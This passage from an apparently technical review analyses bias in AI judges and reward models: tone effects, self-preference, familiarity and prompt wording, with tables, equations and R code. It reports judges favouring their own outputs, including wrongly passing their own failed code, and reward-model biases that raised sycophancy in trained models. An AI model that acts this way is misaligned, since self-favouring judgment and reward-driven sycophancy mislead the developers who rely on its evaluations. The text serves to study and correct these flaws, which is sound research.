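In another part of the study, the typed decision models judged answers on six criteria separately. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone lowered its probability of winning on accuracy by 0.25, nearly as much as on helpfulness (0.26) and more than on creativity (0.14), although the rewrites were supposed to keep the conclusion unchanged. Tone seems to affect these models' judgments of correctness, but they may not separate the criteria well, since they reacted similarly on all six in most of the other tests.

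The study gives the sign and rough size of the valence force for strong emotion compared with plain wording. It can't measure the truth force, because both answers are correct. A separate test comes closest by replacing the better answer's reasoning with nonsense, such as dividing a price by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. The 2026 language models reacted properly in 89% to 97% of cases, so they clearly respond to soundness. But the errors are absurd, and the test never combines them with a change of tone.

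### What changed between 2024 and 2026

*Justice or Prejudice?* tested six language models in 2024 and found that they tended to prefer unemotional text, with cheerfulness doing the least harm and fear the most. It reported how often verdicts stayed the same after an emotional rewrite and how often they stayed the same when the judgment was simply repeated, but didn't subtract one rate from the other. Subtracting them shows that rewriting changed more verdicts than repetition did, by 19 points for ChatGPT and by 29 to 34 for the other five models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5. The difference for GPT-4o is 30 points, the same figure Lukassen and colleagues found for that model two years later.

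So the 2026 models are no better than most of their predecessors. Position bias has fallen much more. The same subtraction gives position effects of 4 to 34 points for the 2024 models and at most 6 for the 2026 models, though GPT-4-Turbo was already at 4.

The difference may exist because developers have known about position bias for years and can easily correct for it by showing each pair in both orders. Tone has no equally simple fix. The judging prompt also mentioned order but not tone, but this can't fully explain the difference, because typed decision models got the same instruction about order and still had position effects of 8 to 24 points.

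The newer judges also penalize other kinds of embellishment. When an invented citation was added to the worse answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose that answer 12 percentage points more often, while the five 2026 language models chose it 14 to 36 points less often. This raised the 2026 models' median accuracy from 67% to 89%, but adding the citation to the better answer instead lowered it to 31%. A benchmark that embellishes only the worse answers would not detect this drop in accuracy.

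### When only the worse answer is emotional

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* includes a sentiment test in its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. Gemini 2.0 Flash added emotion to the answer people had rejected and removed it from the one they had chosen. Filtering left 397 pairs. The *bias sensitivity rate* is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong.

| Judge or reward model | Accuracy on the original pairs | Bias sensitivity rate for sentiment |
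|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 83.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.9% | 5.5% |
| o4-mini | 81.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.7% | 12.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.7% | 22.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 65.2% | 51.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 80.1% | 4.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (reward model) | 76.3% | 14.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but tone misled GPT-3.5 Turbo almost twice as often. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, was slightly more accurate than either, but tone made it lose more than half of its correct verdicts. This is strong evidence that accuracy alone doesn't show how tone affects a judge, although most of these models are now old.

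The low rates for the stronger judges show only that they seldom reward emotion. A judge that penalizes emotion would also get a low rate, because the emotion here is on the worse answer and the penalty pushes verdicts toward the better one. The 3% to 8% for the stronger prompted judges is therefore consistent with the much larger effects that Lukassen and colleagues found with the emotion on the better answer, since their test detects judges that penalize emotion and this one detects judges that reward it.

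The rate also overstates the net damage because it doesn't count wrong verdicts that become right. Across the benchmark's twelve biases, the rewrites and other changes turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts into wrong ones and 291 of its wrong verdicts into correct ones. Its overall rate is 10.2%, but its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. For the stronger Skywork reward model, the numbers are 288 and 243, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the corrected verdicts may come from judges that penalize the added feature, and others may come from changes the rewriting model made by accident.

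In terms of the forces, the rewritten pairs yield only the difference $t - b$, because the better answer is always the less emotional one. The original pairs could supply the missing information if someone measured their tone. Suppose the two original answers are equally emotional and differ in quality by $\Delta T$. A reward model's scores then differ by $t\,\Delta T$. If the rewrite gives the worse answer an advantage of $\Delta V$ in valence, the difference shrinks to $t\,\Delta T - b\,\Delta V$, so the proportion lost is

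$$\frac{b\,\Delta V}{t\,\Delta T}.$$

For the stronger Skywork model, the average gap between the rewards of the better and worse answers fell 7%, from 9.15 to 8.54. That figure combines every bias the benchmark could test on reward models, from length to race, so it isn't an estimate for tone. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* calculated it from stored results for each pair, and repeating the calculation on the 397 sentiment pairs would take little work. Combined with ratings of quality and valence, the result would give a usable estimate of $b/t$.

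### Warmth and confidence

Ordinary model outputs rarely contain emotional outbursts, but they often differ in warmth. EVALUESTEER, a benchmark by Ghate and colleagues, tests how four prompted judges and two reward models respond to these milder differences. Its questions cover topics such as religion, immigration and family, and its answers vary in the values they express and in style.

When the models had no information about the user, they generally preferred cold, formal answers to warm ones, although the preference was statistically significant for only some of them. Most also preferred long answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred short ones. The models tended to favor confident wording, and this was clearest with GPT-4.1-Mini. Because warmth and confidence can both make an answer sound more favorable but had opposite effects on the models' choices, a single valence score that combined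 them might show almost no effect.

The researchers also gave the models a description of the user's values and preferred style. In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's style. When the description didn't say which mattered more, the models chose the stylistic match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The gap was 47 points for one of the reward models, Skywork-Qwen. A profile contained about 200 statements on values and only four on style, but the preference for style remained when the researchers used four of each, so the difference in quantity doesn't fully explain it.

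EVALUESTEER varies content and style independently, so its data could be used to estimate the effect of each on a judge's choices. But the content effect would measure how well the judge matches answers to a particular person's values, and a judge that does this well can still miss a false claim. The 165,888 comparisons also come from only 24 conversations, combined with many user profiles and styles. The results are therefore precise for those conversations but are weaker evidence of how the models would respond to warmth in, for example, a coding explanation.

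### When style and quality conflict

Reward models can give the higher score to the answer that people like less, at least when style favors that answer. Liu and colleagues, who developed the BIASREDUCER method, collected 1,000 pairs of answers from real conversations. In each pair, people had preferred the shorter answer, and the rejected one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. On average, five reward models agreed with people on only 32.8% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

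That figure covers only pairs in which style and preference conflict, so it doesn't measure the models' general accuracy. As in JudgeBiasBench, the result reflects the difference between two effects. Here the second effect is the models' response to length and formatting, so the result doesn't measure tone bias, but it does show how strongly a reward model can respond to surface features.

BIASREDUCER makes a model's scores depend less on features such as length, without retraining the model. It finds a direction in the model's internal representation that varies with the feature and reduces the score's dependence on that direction. Accuracy on the 1,000 pairs rose to 50.8%, which is still no better than guessing. On the seven JudgeBiasBench tests of response style, which include sentiment, it rose from 67.0% to 73.9%. The method has no correction for sentiment itself, but it has related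 ones for confidence, flattery and the use of emojis and exclamation marks.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models on rewards from the original and edited reward models. Llama-3.2-3B's sycophancy score rose from 0.06 to 0.11 with the original rewards but fell to 0.03 with the edited ones, and response quality was practically the same (4.02 and 4.01 out of 10). Qwen3-4B's responses grew from 274 to 331 words with the original rewards but only to 285 with the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 rated quality and sycophancy, so its own biases may have affected those results, but not the word counts.

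### How large the effects are, and what a joint estimate would add

The largest tone effect in these studies is a penalty for strong emotion. A typical 2026 language model chooses the better answer 97% of the time when that answer is plain but only 30% of the time when it is emotional, a drop of 4.3 in log-odds (from 3.5 to −0.8). A cheerful tone alone lowers the log-odds by about 3.2, nearly as much as the whole advantage the better answer had from being clearer. Replacing the better answer's reasoning with nonsense lowers them by about 6. These figures are rough averages over very different prompts, but they suggest that tone is more than a minor problem.

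Strong judges reward emotion much less, and the reward models in EVALUESTEER favor coldness, if anything. The studies provide little evidence about the most ordinary case, a correct or incorrect answer with one or two pleasant phrases. Results for answers written cheerfully throughout can't simply be scaled down to that case, because a little warmth might raise a score even if a lot of it lowers the score.

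None of the five studies gives a judge right and wrong answers in both plain and cheerful versions, and no other study from 2026 appears to have reported the effects of both correctness and tone from such a test. Two judges that give clarity the same weight and penalize a cheerful tone by 3.2 in log-odds would get the same results in Lukassen and colleagues' tone test, where every answer is correct. But if correctness adds 8 to the log-odds for one judge and 2 for the other, the first would prefer a cheerful right answer to a plain wrong one 99% of the time, and the second would do so 23% of the time.

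A joint test could add a wrong version of each clear answer to their 150 questions, in both plain and cheerful wording. Running it would be cheap, since their full set of 15,195 requests cost between $0.26 and $3.11 for each typed decision model in its simpler formats, and between about $5 and $111 for each 2026 language model. Most of the expense would be paying people to check that the cheerful versions are as clear as the plain ones.

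## Does familiarity with the evaluated model change accuracy or bias?

People who know someone well tend to describe that person with higher normative and distinctive accuracy and less positivity bias, while people who like someone more tend to show the opposite on all three measures. Weßels-van-Zalk and colleagues found this with 549 informants who described 73 people, and again in a preregistered replication with 1,352 informants and 189 people. Knowing and liking usually go together, so a study that measured only "closeness" might have found little, because the two effects would partly cancel out.

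An experiment can change liking without changing how well people know each other. In *The effect of dislike on accuracy and bias in person perception*, Zimmermann, Schindler and colleagues (2018) gave 84 participants invented feedback on how positively or negatively each of four strangers had rated them, then showed them the strangers on video. Participants disliked the strangers who had supposedly rated them badly. As the other study would suggest, dislike lowered positivity bias and raised normative accuracy. But it also lowered distinctive accuracy, whereas in the other study people who liked the target had lower distinctive accuracy. The two studies agree that liking makes judgments more favorable, but they conflict on whether it helps people see what is particular to someone. Dislike may have reduced accuracy here because people pay less attention to the particulars of a stranger who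 has rated them badly.

### What familiarity could mean for an AI judge

An AI judge can be familiar with a text because it wrote the text, because a model from the same family did, or because it assigns the text a high probability, usually measured as the average log-probability per token. These three kinds of familiarity overlap, since a model usually assigns a high probability to its own text and models in a family often share training data. A reward model doesn't write anything, so it can be familiar only with text from its base model's family or text to which its base model assigns a high probability.

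None of these kinds of familiarity separates a judge's knowledge of a model from its bias toward that model. Researchers can ask a person how well she knows a colleague and then how much she likes him, but an AI judge's shared training with another model might both help it notice that model's typical mistakes and make it favor that model's style. Shared training could also make the judge miss mistakes. A model that learned the wrong date for a battle will probably write that date in an answer and accept it when grading.

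These possibilities correspond to different terms in the moderator equation. If $F$ is 1 when a judge scores its own output and 0 otherwise, the equation becomes

$$J = b_0 + tT + bV + mF + pTF + qVF + E.$$

The bonus $m$ for the judge's own output at average truth and valence is positive if the judge favors its own output in general. The change in the truth force, $p$, is positive if the judge knows the author's mistakes better, but negative if it shares them. If the judge responds more strongly to warm wording in its own answers, $q$ is positive.

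Suppose wrong answers have a truth of 2 and right ones 8, and tone doesn't vary. A judge gives these average scores:

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers | 4 | 8 |
| The judge's own answers | 6 | 8 |

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the average bonus $m$ is 1 point. The truth force is 4/6 = 0.67 for other models' answers and 2/6 = 0.33 for the judge's own, so $p$ is −0.33. A developer who corrected only for the average bonus would subtract 1 point from the score of each of the judge's own answers, leaving the wrong ones a point too high compared with other models' answers and the right ones a point too low.

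### Favoritism or better answers

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, because they may be better. The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues controls for answer quality by including human scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially on faithfulness to the source. The Claude and GPT judges also favored other models in their families, but the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The biases were often small, but most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bonus of about 0.02 could change which of two strong models ranked higher.

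The self-bonus in this regression is the same for good and bad answers, so it estimates $m$ and leaves out $p$ and $q$. Noisy human scores could create a false bonus for a model that writes better answers than most, just as they can create a false valence force. Agreement between the human raters was low on average (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with those of AI judges from an excluded family, so noise in the human scores is a less likely explanation.

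Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced human scores with the combined verdicts of three AI judges that were not under test. They measured self-preference as the share of comparisons a model awarded to itself minus the share the three judges awarded to it. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated itself against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, giving itself 52.3% of the wins when the three judges gave it 54.5%. Qwen would have appeared to favor itself if its verdicts had been compared only with Llama's, which gave Qwen 50.0%.

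A judge can get a high self-preference score without favoring its own answers. One that chooses at random awards itself half the wins, so if its answers deserve only 10%, it scores 40 percentage points. Its fault is a truth force of zero, meaning that its choices don't depend on which answer is better. Small models may therefore be less biased than they seemed on this measure, where Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14B version scored 2.1.

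The measure also depends on how close the answers are in quality. A self-bonus of 0.5 in log-odds raises a model's share of wins from 50% to 62% against an equal opponent, but only from 88% to 92% against a much weaker one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the measured self-preference is really poor judgment. Their method has three steps:

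1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway.
2. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and record the probability again.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first.

Only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in 37,448 comparisons remained after this subtraction. The subtraction also changed the result for small models on Chen and colleagues' released AlpacaEval questions and answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, but it voted for other models' inferior answers about as often, a difference of −0.2 points. The difference was 9.2 points for the 14B model and 11.9 for the 32B model. The larger models made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of their mistakes favored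 their own answers.

Shared beliefs might explain some of the remaining self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B still favored its own wrong answers by 23 points, although only 58 questions qualified. A judge that believes the answer is B will vote for its own B over the correct C, but may reject another model's D. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only replacement answers with the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar but less precise, which suggests that shared beliefs don't fully explain the preference.

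### When the answers are equally good

Another way to rule out differences in quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 questions. They paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a 10-point scale and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. They counted a judge as choosing its own answer only if it did so both times.

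LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of these pairs. To get a baseline, the researchers paired equally good answers from other models, designated one answer in each pair, and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. LongCat did so 43.4% of the time, so its self-preference was 74.1 − 43.4 = 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, at 19.3 − 42.2 = −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favored themselves and nine significantly disfavored themselves, so self-preference isn't a general property of AI judges.

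Yang and colleagues meant the baseline to remove general preferences for style or length, but it doesn't seem to be able to. Either answer in a pair from other models can be the designated one, so the baseline averages half the share of pairs in which the judge chooses consistently, whatever it prefers. Suppose a judge always chooses the warmer answer and always writes the warmest one. It would choose its own answer every time and have a baseline of 50%, so its self-preference would be 50 points even if it would treat the same text from any other model identically. A regression that includes valence would attribute this effect to $b$ instead of $m$.

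The paired answers may not be equally good either, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap. Three human experts grouped answers from a deliberately difficult set by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. This reasonably supports the method, but a model whose answers were scored slightly too low could still seem to favor itself.

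### Different judges, same text

Researchers don't need to measure a text's quality if they compare how different judges score it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using four families of open-weight models and 9,312 pairwise judgments. No model judged its own answers, so the study measures judges' preference for other models in their own family.

The Qwen judge supported its own family's answers 16.0 points more than other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed almost no such gap. But Qwen wrote the best answers overall and Yi the worst, so the researchers compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. Both families had a 7.6-point advantage with their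 own judge, which the first comparison had exaggerated for Qwen and hidden for Yi.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to current models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each model ranked all eight answers to every question with authorship hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

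Rankings and scores sometimes gave opposite results. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Presumably it scored all answers severely, and competing answers even lower than its own. Its overall severity, which belongs in $b_0$, therefore hid its self-preference in the scores but not in the ranks.

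The physicians' review of these answers is still incomplete, so the study can't show whether the judges overrated their own answers or the other judges underrated them. Unusual scoring standards could also explain the difference. If GPT-5.6 Sol gives more credit for detail than other judges do and also writes more detailed answers, it will rank its own answers higher than they do, even if it applies the same standard to every answer.

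Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the models had recognizable tastes. Yet after a regression accounted for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, the average bonus that judges gave their own selections was only 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

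That estimate leaves out two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. With all ten judges, the ordinary regression gave a bonus of 0.18 points. When the regression let the bonus differ between judges, the average bonus was not significant, but individual judges' bonuses had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. Individual judges can therefore clearly favor or disfavor their own selections even when the average bonus is near zero.

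### Probable text

On average, judges gave their own answers no bonus when the answers contained no prose, which suggests that wording matters. Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style. The self-preference score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4.

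Judges may favor answers from their own family partly because they prefer wording they find probable. Awuni and colleagues measured the log-probability that each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. It averaged −0.69 per token for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers, so tokens from its own family were typically about twice as probable. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds, a drop of 61%. This drop doesn't show that probability caused 61% of the preference. An answer could be both more probable and better by the judge's standards, and adding a predictor to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients even without such overlap.

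Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested in *One Bias After Another* whether reward models favor the style of particular language models. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. To measure how typical a response was of one model, they took its length-adjusted log-probability under that model and subtracted the median under the other nine. They needed the subtraction because bland, common phrasing is probable under every model.

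For each of five reward models, the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value. Correlations with the style of individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value, some positive and some negative. Based on the squared correlations, style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

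These correlations don't control for quality, so they may partly reflect some models giving better answers. They also pool responses to different prompts, even though the overall level of a reward can vary arbitrarily between prompts. Each prompt in the dataset has one preferred and one rejected response, so an analyst could compare rewards within prompts and include a measure of quality.

### Does familiarity change the truth force?

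Most of these studies estimate a single preference, but from answers of different quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues averaged it over all answers, Yang and colleagues measured it on equally good answers, and Roytburg and colleagues measured it on answers that should lose. If familiarity changes the truth force, the three methods can give different results for the same judge.

Direct evidence on the truth force requires having a judge score its own right and wrong answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come closest. They asked judges whether outputs met requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or passing a unit test. For requirements that an output had failed, they compared how often the judge wrongly passed its own outputs and those of unrelated models.

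On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed solutions as those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple instructions, most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.3, and only two were significantly above 1. A few errors can produce a large ratio if a judge almost never passes other models' failures. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for task difficulty, but GPT-5's failures may be subtler than those of weaker models.

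A judge's pass rate on failed outputs also can't show whether the judge is more lenient or less accurate. Suppose a judge passes 95% of other models' correct outputs and 5% of their failures, but 20% of its own failures. If it also passes 95% of its own correct outputs, its sensitivity $d'$ falls from 3.3 to 2.5, so familiarity has made it less accurate. If it passes 99.3% of them, $d'$ stays at 3.3 and the judge is only more lenient toward its own outputs. Pombal and colleagues' data include verdicts on correct outputs, so calculating both pass rates would take little extra work.

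A lower truth force might also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored its own answers in Yang and colleagues' test but scored its own failing code too high in another. A judge that underrates its good answers and overrates its bad ones has a negative $p$. But the first test used general questions and the second used code, so the difference may come from the task instead.

None of these studies measured tone, so they provide no estimate of $q$. If a judge's self-preference fell after a neutral rewrite, the judge might no longer recognize its own style, or the rewrite might have removed a tone that the judge rewards in any answer.

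### A design that estimates all three effects

A suitable test set would contain right and wrong answers from several models, each in a plain and a favorable version. Every model would judge all of them. The wrong answers should be real mistakes, collected by sampling each question several times, because planted errors can't be used to test whether a judge and the model it evaluates make the same mistakes. Each model should write both versions of its own answers, since a rewrite by another model could remove the style that makes them familiar. The set needs the same checks on facts, length and rated tone as any other crossed set.

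With four models, 200 questions per author and four versions per question, there would be 3,200 texts and 12,800 scores. The authors don't need to answer the same questions, because the self-preference estimate comes from different judges scoring the same text. In R, the regression is:

```r
# own is 1 if the judge wrote the text, 0 otherwise
lmer(score_c ~ (judge + author + own) * (truth_c + valence_c) +
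       (1 + truth_c + valence_c || question) +
       (1 | output), data = d)
```

The coefficient on `own` is $m$, and the coefficients on its products with truth and valence are $p$ and $q$, averaged over judges. The judge terms keep a judge that rewards warmth in every answer from appearing to favor itself. The author terms account for differences between the models' answers that the truth and valence measures miss. The developer needs at least three judges to estimate a separate bonus for each one. With two, the developer can estimate only the sum of their bonuses.

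To test for familiarity with a model family, the developer can add a second indicator for answers by other models in the judge's family, which requires at least two models from some families. If the judges' token probabilities are available, the developer can also replace `own` with the log-probability that the judge assigns to each text, minus the other judges' average for that text. If $m$ is large for the `own` indicator but close to zero once the regression includes probability, the judge probably favors wording to which it assigns high probability, regardless of who wrote it.

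Detecting a change in accuracy or tone bias takes more data than detecting either effect itself. The difference between two independent estimates of a tone effect has twice the variance of either estimate, so detecting a change as large as the effect takes about twice as many questions as detecting the effect. Detecting a change half as large takes about eight times as many.

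## Does the wording of the judging prompt change accuracy or bias?

A one-sentence instruction can make people more accurate in one way and less accurate in another. In *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, Biesanz and Human randomly assigned some participants the goal of forming accurate impressions of others and gave the rest no goal. The instruction raised distinctive accuracy, so people saw more of what was particular to each person, but it lowered normative accuracy and made their impressions less positive. A single agreement score could have shown no change, because the gain and the loss could offset each other.

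Telling an AI judge to be careful may make it check answers more closely, score everything lower, or pay less attention to tone.

### Comparing two prompts

Take the invented judge from the earlier worked example. Under a plain prompt, it has a directional bias of 1.3, a truth force of 0.5 and a valence force of 0.4. Suppose that under a second prompt, which asks for fact-checking before the score, these become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Wrong and right answers still have truths of 2 and 8, plain and warm versions have valences of 3 and 7, and both scales average 5. The average scores are then:

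| Answer | Plain prompt | Fact-checking prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Wrong, warm | 5.6 | 4.4 | −1.2 |
| Right, plain | 7.0 | 7.2 | +0.2 |
| Right, warm | 8.6 | 8.0 | −0.6 |

With the prompt as the moderator, coded 0 for plain and 1 for fact-checking, the table gives all three effects:

- The four changes average −0.5, so directional bias falls by half a point ($m = -0.5$).
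- The gap between right and wrong answers grows from 3.0 to 3.6 points. Dividing the extra 0.6 by the 6-point truth gap gives $p = 0.1$.
- The gap between warm and plain answers shrinks from 1.6 to 0.8 points. Dividing the change by the 4-point valence gap gives $q = -0.2$.

The warm wrong answer loses the most, 1.2 points. Lower leniency accounts for 0.5 of this, the stronger truth force for 0.3 and the weaker valence force for 0.4. A developer who tried the new prompt only on warm wrong answers couldn't tell this judge from one that had become 1.2 points stricter on every answer. Testing the plain right answer as well would show the difference, because the stricter judge would give it 5.8 instead of 7.2.

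Every judge should score every output under both prompts, each time in a new conversation. The analyst can then subtract one score from the other:

$$J_{\text{fact-check}} - J_{\text{plain}} = m + pT + qV + \text{error}.$$

Anything about a question or an output that affects both scores equally cancels out. In R, this gives the three effects for each judge:

```r
# One row per judge and output, with both scores in the row
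wide$change <- wide$score_factcheck - wide$score_plain
lm(change ~ 0 + judge + judge:truth_c + judge:valence_c, data = wide)
```

The analyst should cluster the standard errors by question. Using the same questions under both prompts also reduces the number of questions needed, because much of the variation in the tone effect between questions cancels. If each score has a random error of 1.2 points and the change in the tone effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 40 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the fall in the tone effect from 1.6 to 0.8 points. Detecting the 0.6-point improvement on truth takes about 70 questions.

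The effect may come from the particular wording rather than the instruction to check facts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning, one beginning "You are an impartial judge" and the other asking for a fair and unbiased evaluator and giving step-by-step instructions. It ran each prompt 20 times on 10 questions with two judges, and the majority verdict differed between the prompts on several questions. Ten questions are too few to show how common this is, but a developer should write at least two versions of each prompt and check that the difference between prompts is larger than the difference between versions of the same prompt.

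### When the score should change

A new prompt may also change what counts as a good answer, in which case a different score can be correct. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four judges a strict safety rubric and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts changed, and at least 99% of those changes were from unsafe to safe. A response can break a strict rule and satisfy a lenient one, so the correct labels changed along with the prompt. An analyst who kept the strict labels for both prompts would conclude that the judges were too lenient when they were following the rubric they had been given.

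Reward models usually have no judging prompt, but changing the user's question can reverse the effect of tone for the same reason. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question described earlier. More positive words, as measured by two word lists, got higher rewards. Asking for the "best" thing gave very similar results, but when the question asked for the "worst" thing, negative words got higher rewards, as they should, since "love" is a bad answer to that question.

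These slopes on sentiment are therefore not valence forces. In the positive question, a word's aptness rises with its sentiment, and in the negative one it falls. If it rises and falls by the same amount $c$ per point of sentiment, the two slopes are

$$b + tc \quad\text{and}\quad b - tc,$$

so their average is the valence force. Slopes of 0.30 and −0.20, for example, would give a valence force of 0.05 and an effect of aptness of 0.25. An analyst could apply this to the published scores, but only as a rough estimate, because the symmetry is doubtful. Christian and colleagues found that "best" and "worst" were not simple opposites for these models. Words such as "depends" scored well on both questions. Most models also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones when the question was positive, while only half showed the opposite pattern when it was negative.

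### Rewordings that leave the task unchanged

If two prompts ask for the same thing but lead a judge to give the same response different scores, at least one of the scores is wrong. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) varied a prompt that asks for a score from 1 to 5 without changing what it asks for. It listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Five judges scored the same responses with the original and changed prompts.

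Many scores changed, but accuracy often didn't fall. With the rubric in descending order, 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores on BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses with human ratings) changed, but their correlation with the human ratings rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56. For GPT-4o, 24% of scores changed and the correlation went from 0.61 to 0.62. The share of scores that change is therefore a poor measure of lost accuracy. However, the correlation can stay stable even if a judge becomes more or less lenient or responds differently to tone.

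The same study added a reference answer with a score attached. When that score was between 1 and 4, three of the five judges tended to grade responses close to it, so the attached score is a bias variable in West and Kenny's original sense. Adding a reference answer with the full score of 5 changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, but accuracy with this prompt was among the highest. A good reference answer gives the judge new information, so many of those changes were probably corrections.

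Yes-or-no questions can also bias a model's answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, as people do in surveys. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void", while other prompts asked whether the clause was valid or whether the model agreed that it was. Braun found no tendency to agree and concluded that in English the models lean toward "no", regardless of what "no" means for the classification.

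The published counts support only part of this conclusion. These are GPT-4o's answers to the English questions:

| Wording | Answers meaning the first option | Answers meaning the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral choice | 2,129 | 1,265 |
| "Is this clause valid?" | 1,249 (yes) | 2,145 (no) |
| "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" | 1,476 (no) | 1,918 (yes) |

Braun compares the 1,476 "no" answers in the last row with the 1,265 choices of the second option and reports a 17% increase. But "no" means the first option in that row, so the correct baseline is the 2,129 choices of the first option, and the count fell by 31%. The corrected comparison shows a fall for all five models. This pattern looks more like a shift away from the first option than a bias toward the word "no". Listing that option first in the neutral prompt may have given it an advantage that the other wordings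 removed.

In either case, the shift mainly changes the judge's directional bias, and its effect on accuracy depends on the errors the judge was already making. More "no" answers lowered accuracy on one task where Llama-3.3-70B had only 9 false positives, but raised it on another where 48% of Mistral-Small's answers were false positives under the neutral wording. A developer whose judge gives yes-or-no verdicts can ask the judge whether each answer is correct and, separately, whether it is wrong. If the two approval rates differ, the wording is affecting the verdicts.

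Adding detail to a prompt may also change directional bias more than accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that detailed instructions and examples hardly affected the accuracy of ten models in classifying answers, which averaged 96.5%, but the share of errors in which the judge approved a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. The overall change in leniency is small because a judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors on the 600 answers. Roughly six of them changed from wrong approvals to wrong rejections, which lowers the overall approval rate by about 2 points. Reducing the models' reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

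The choice of scale can have larger effects. When the same models rated the toxicity of sentences from −3 to 3, their ratings averaged 0.31 points too high after conversion to the human raters' seven-point scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models treated zero as "neutral" rather than the midpoint. Longer prompts that described each point on the scale reduced the error.

Judging prompts sometimes include the source of a text, which can change the score even when the text stays the same. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no source, and the others named a model, a person, or a person from France, China or the United States.

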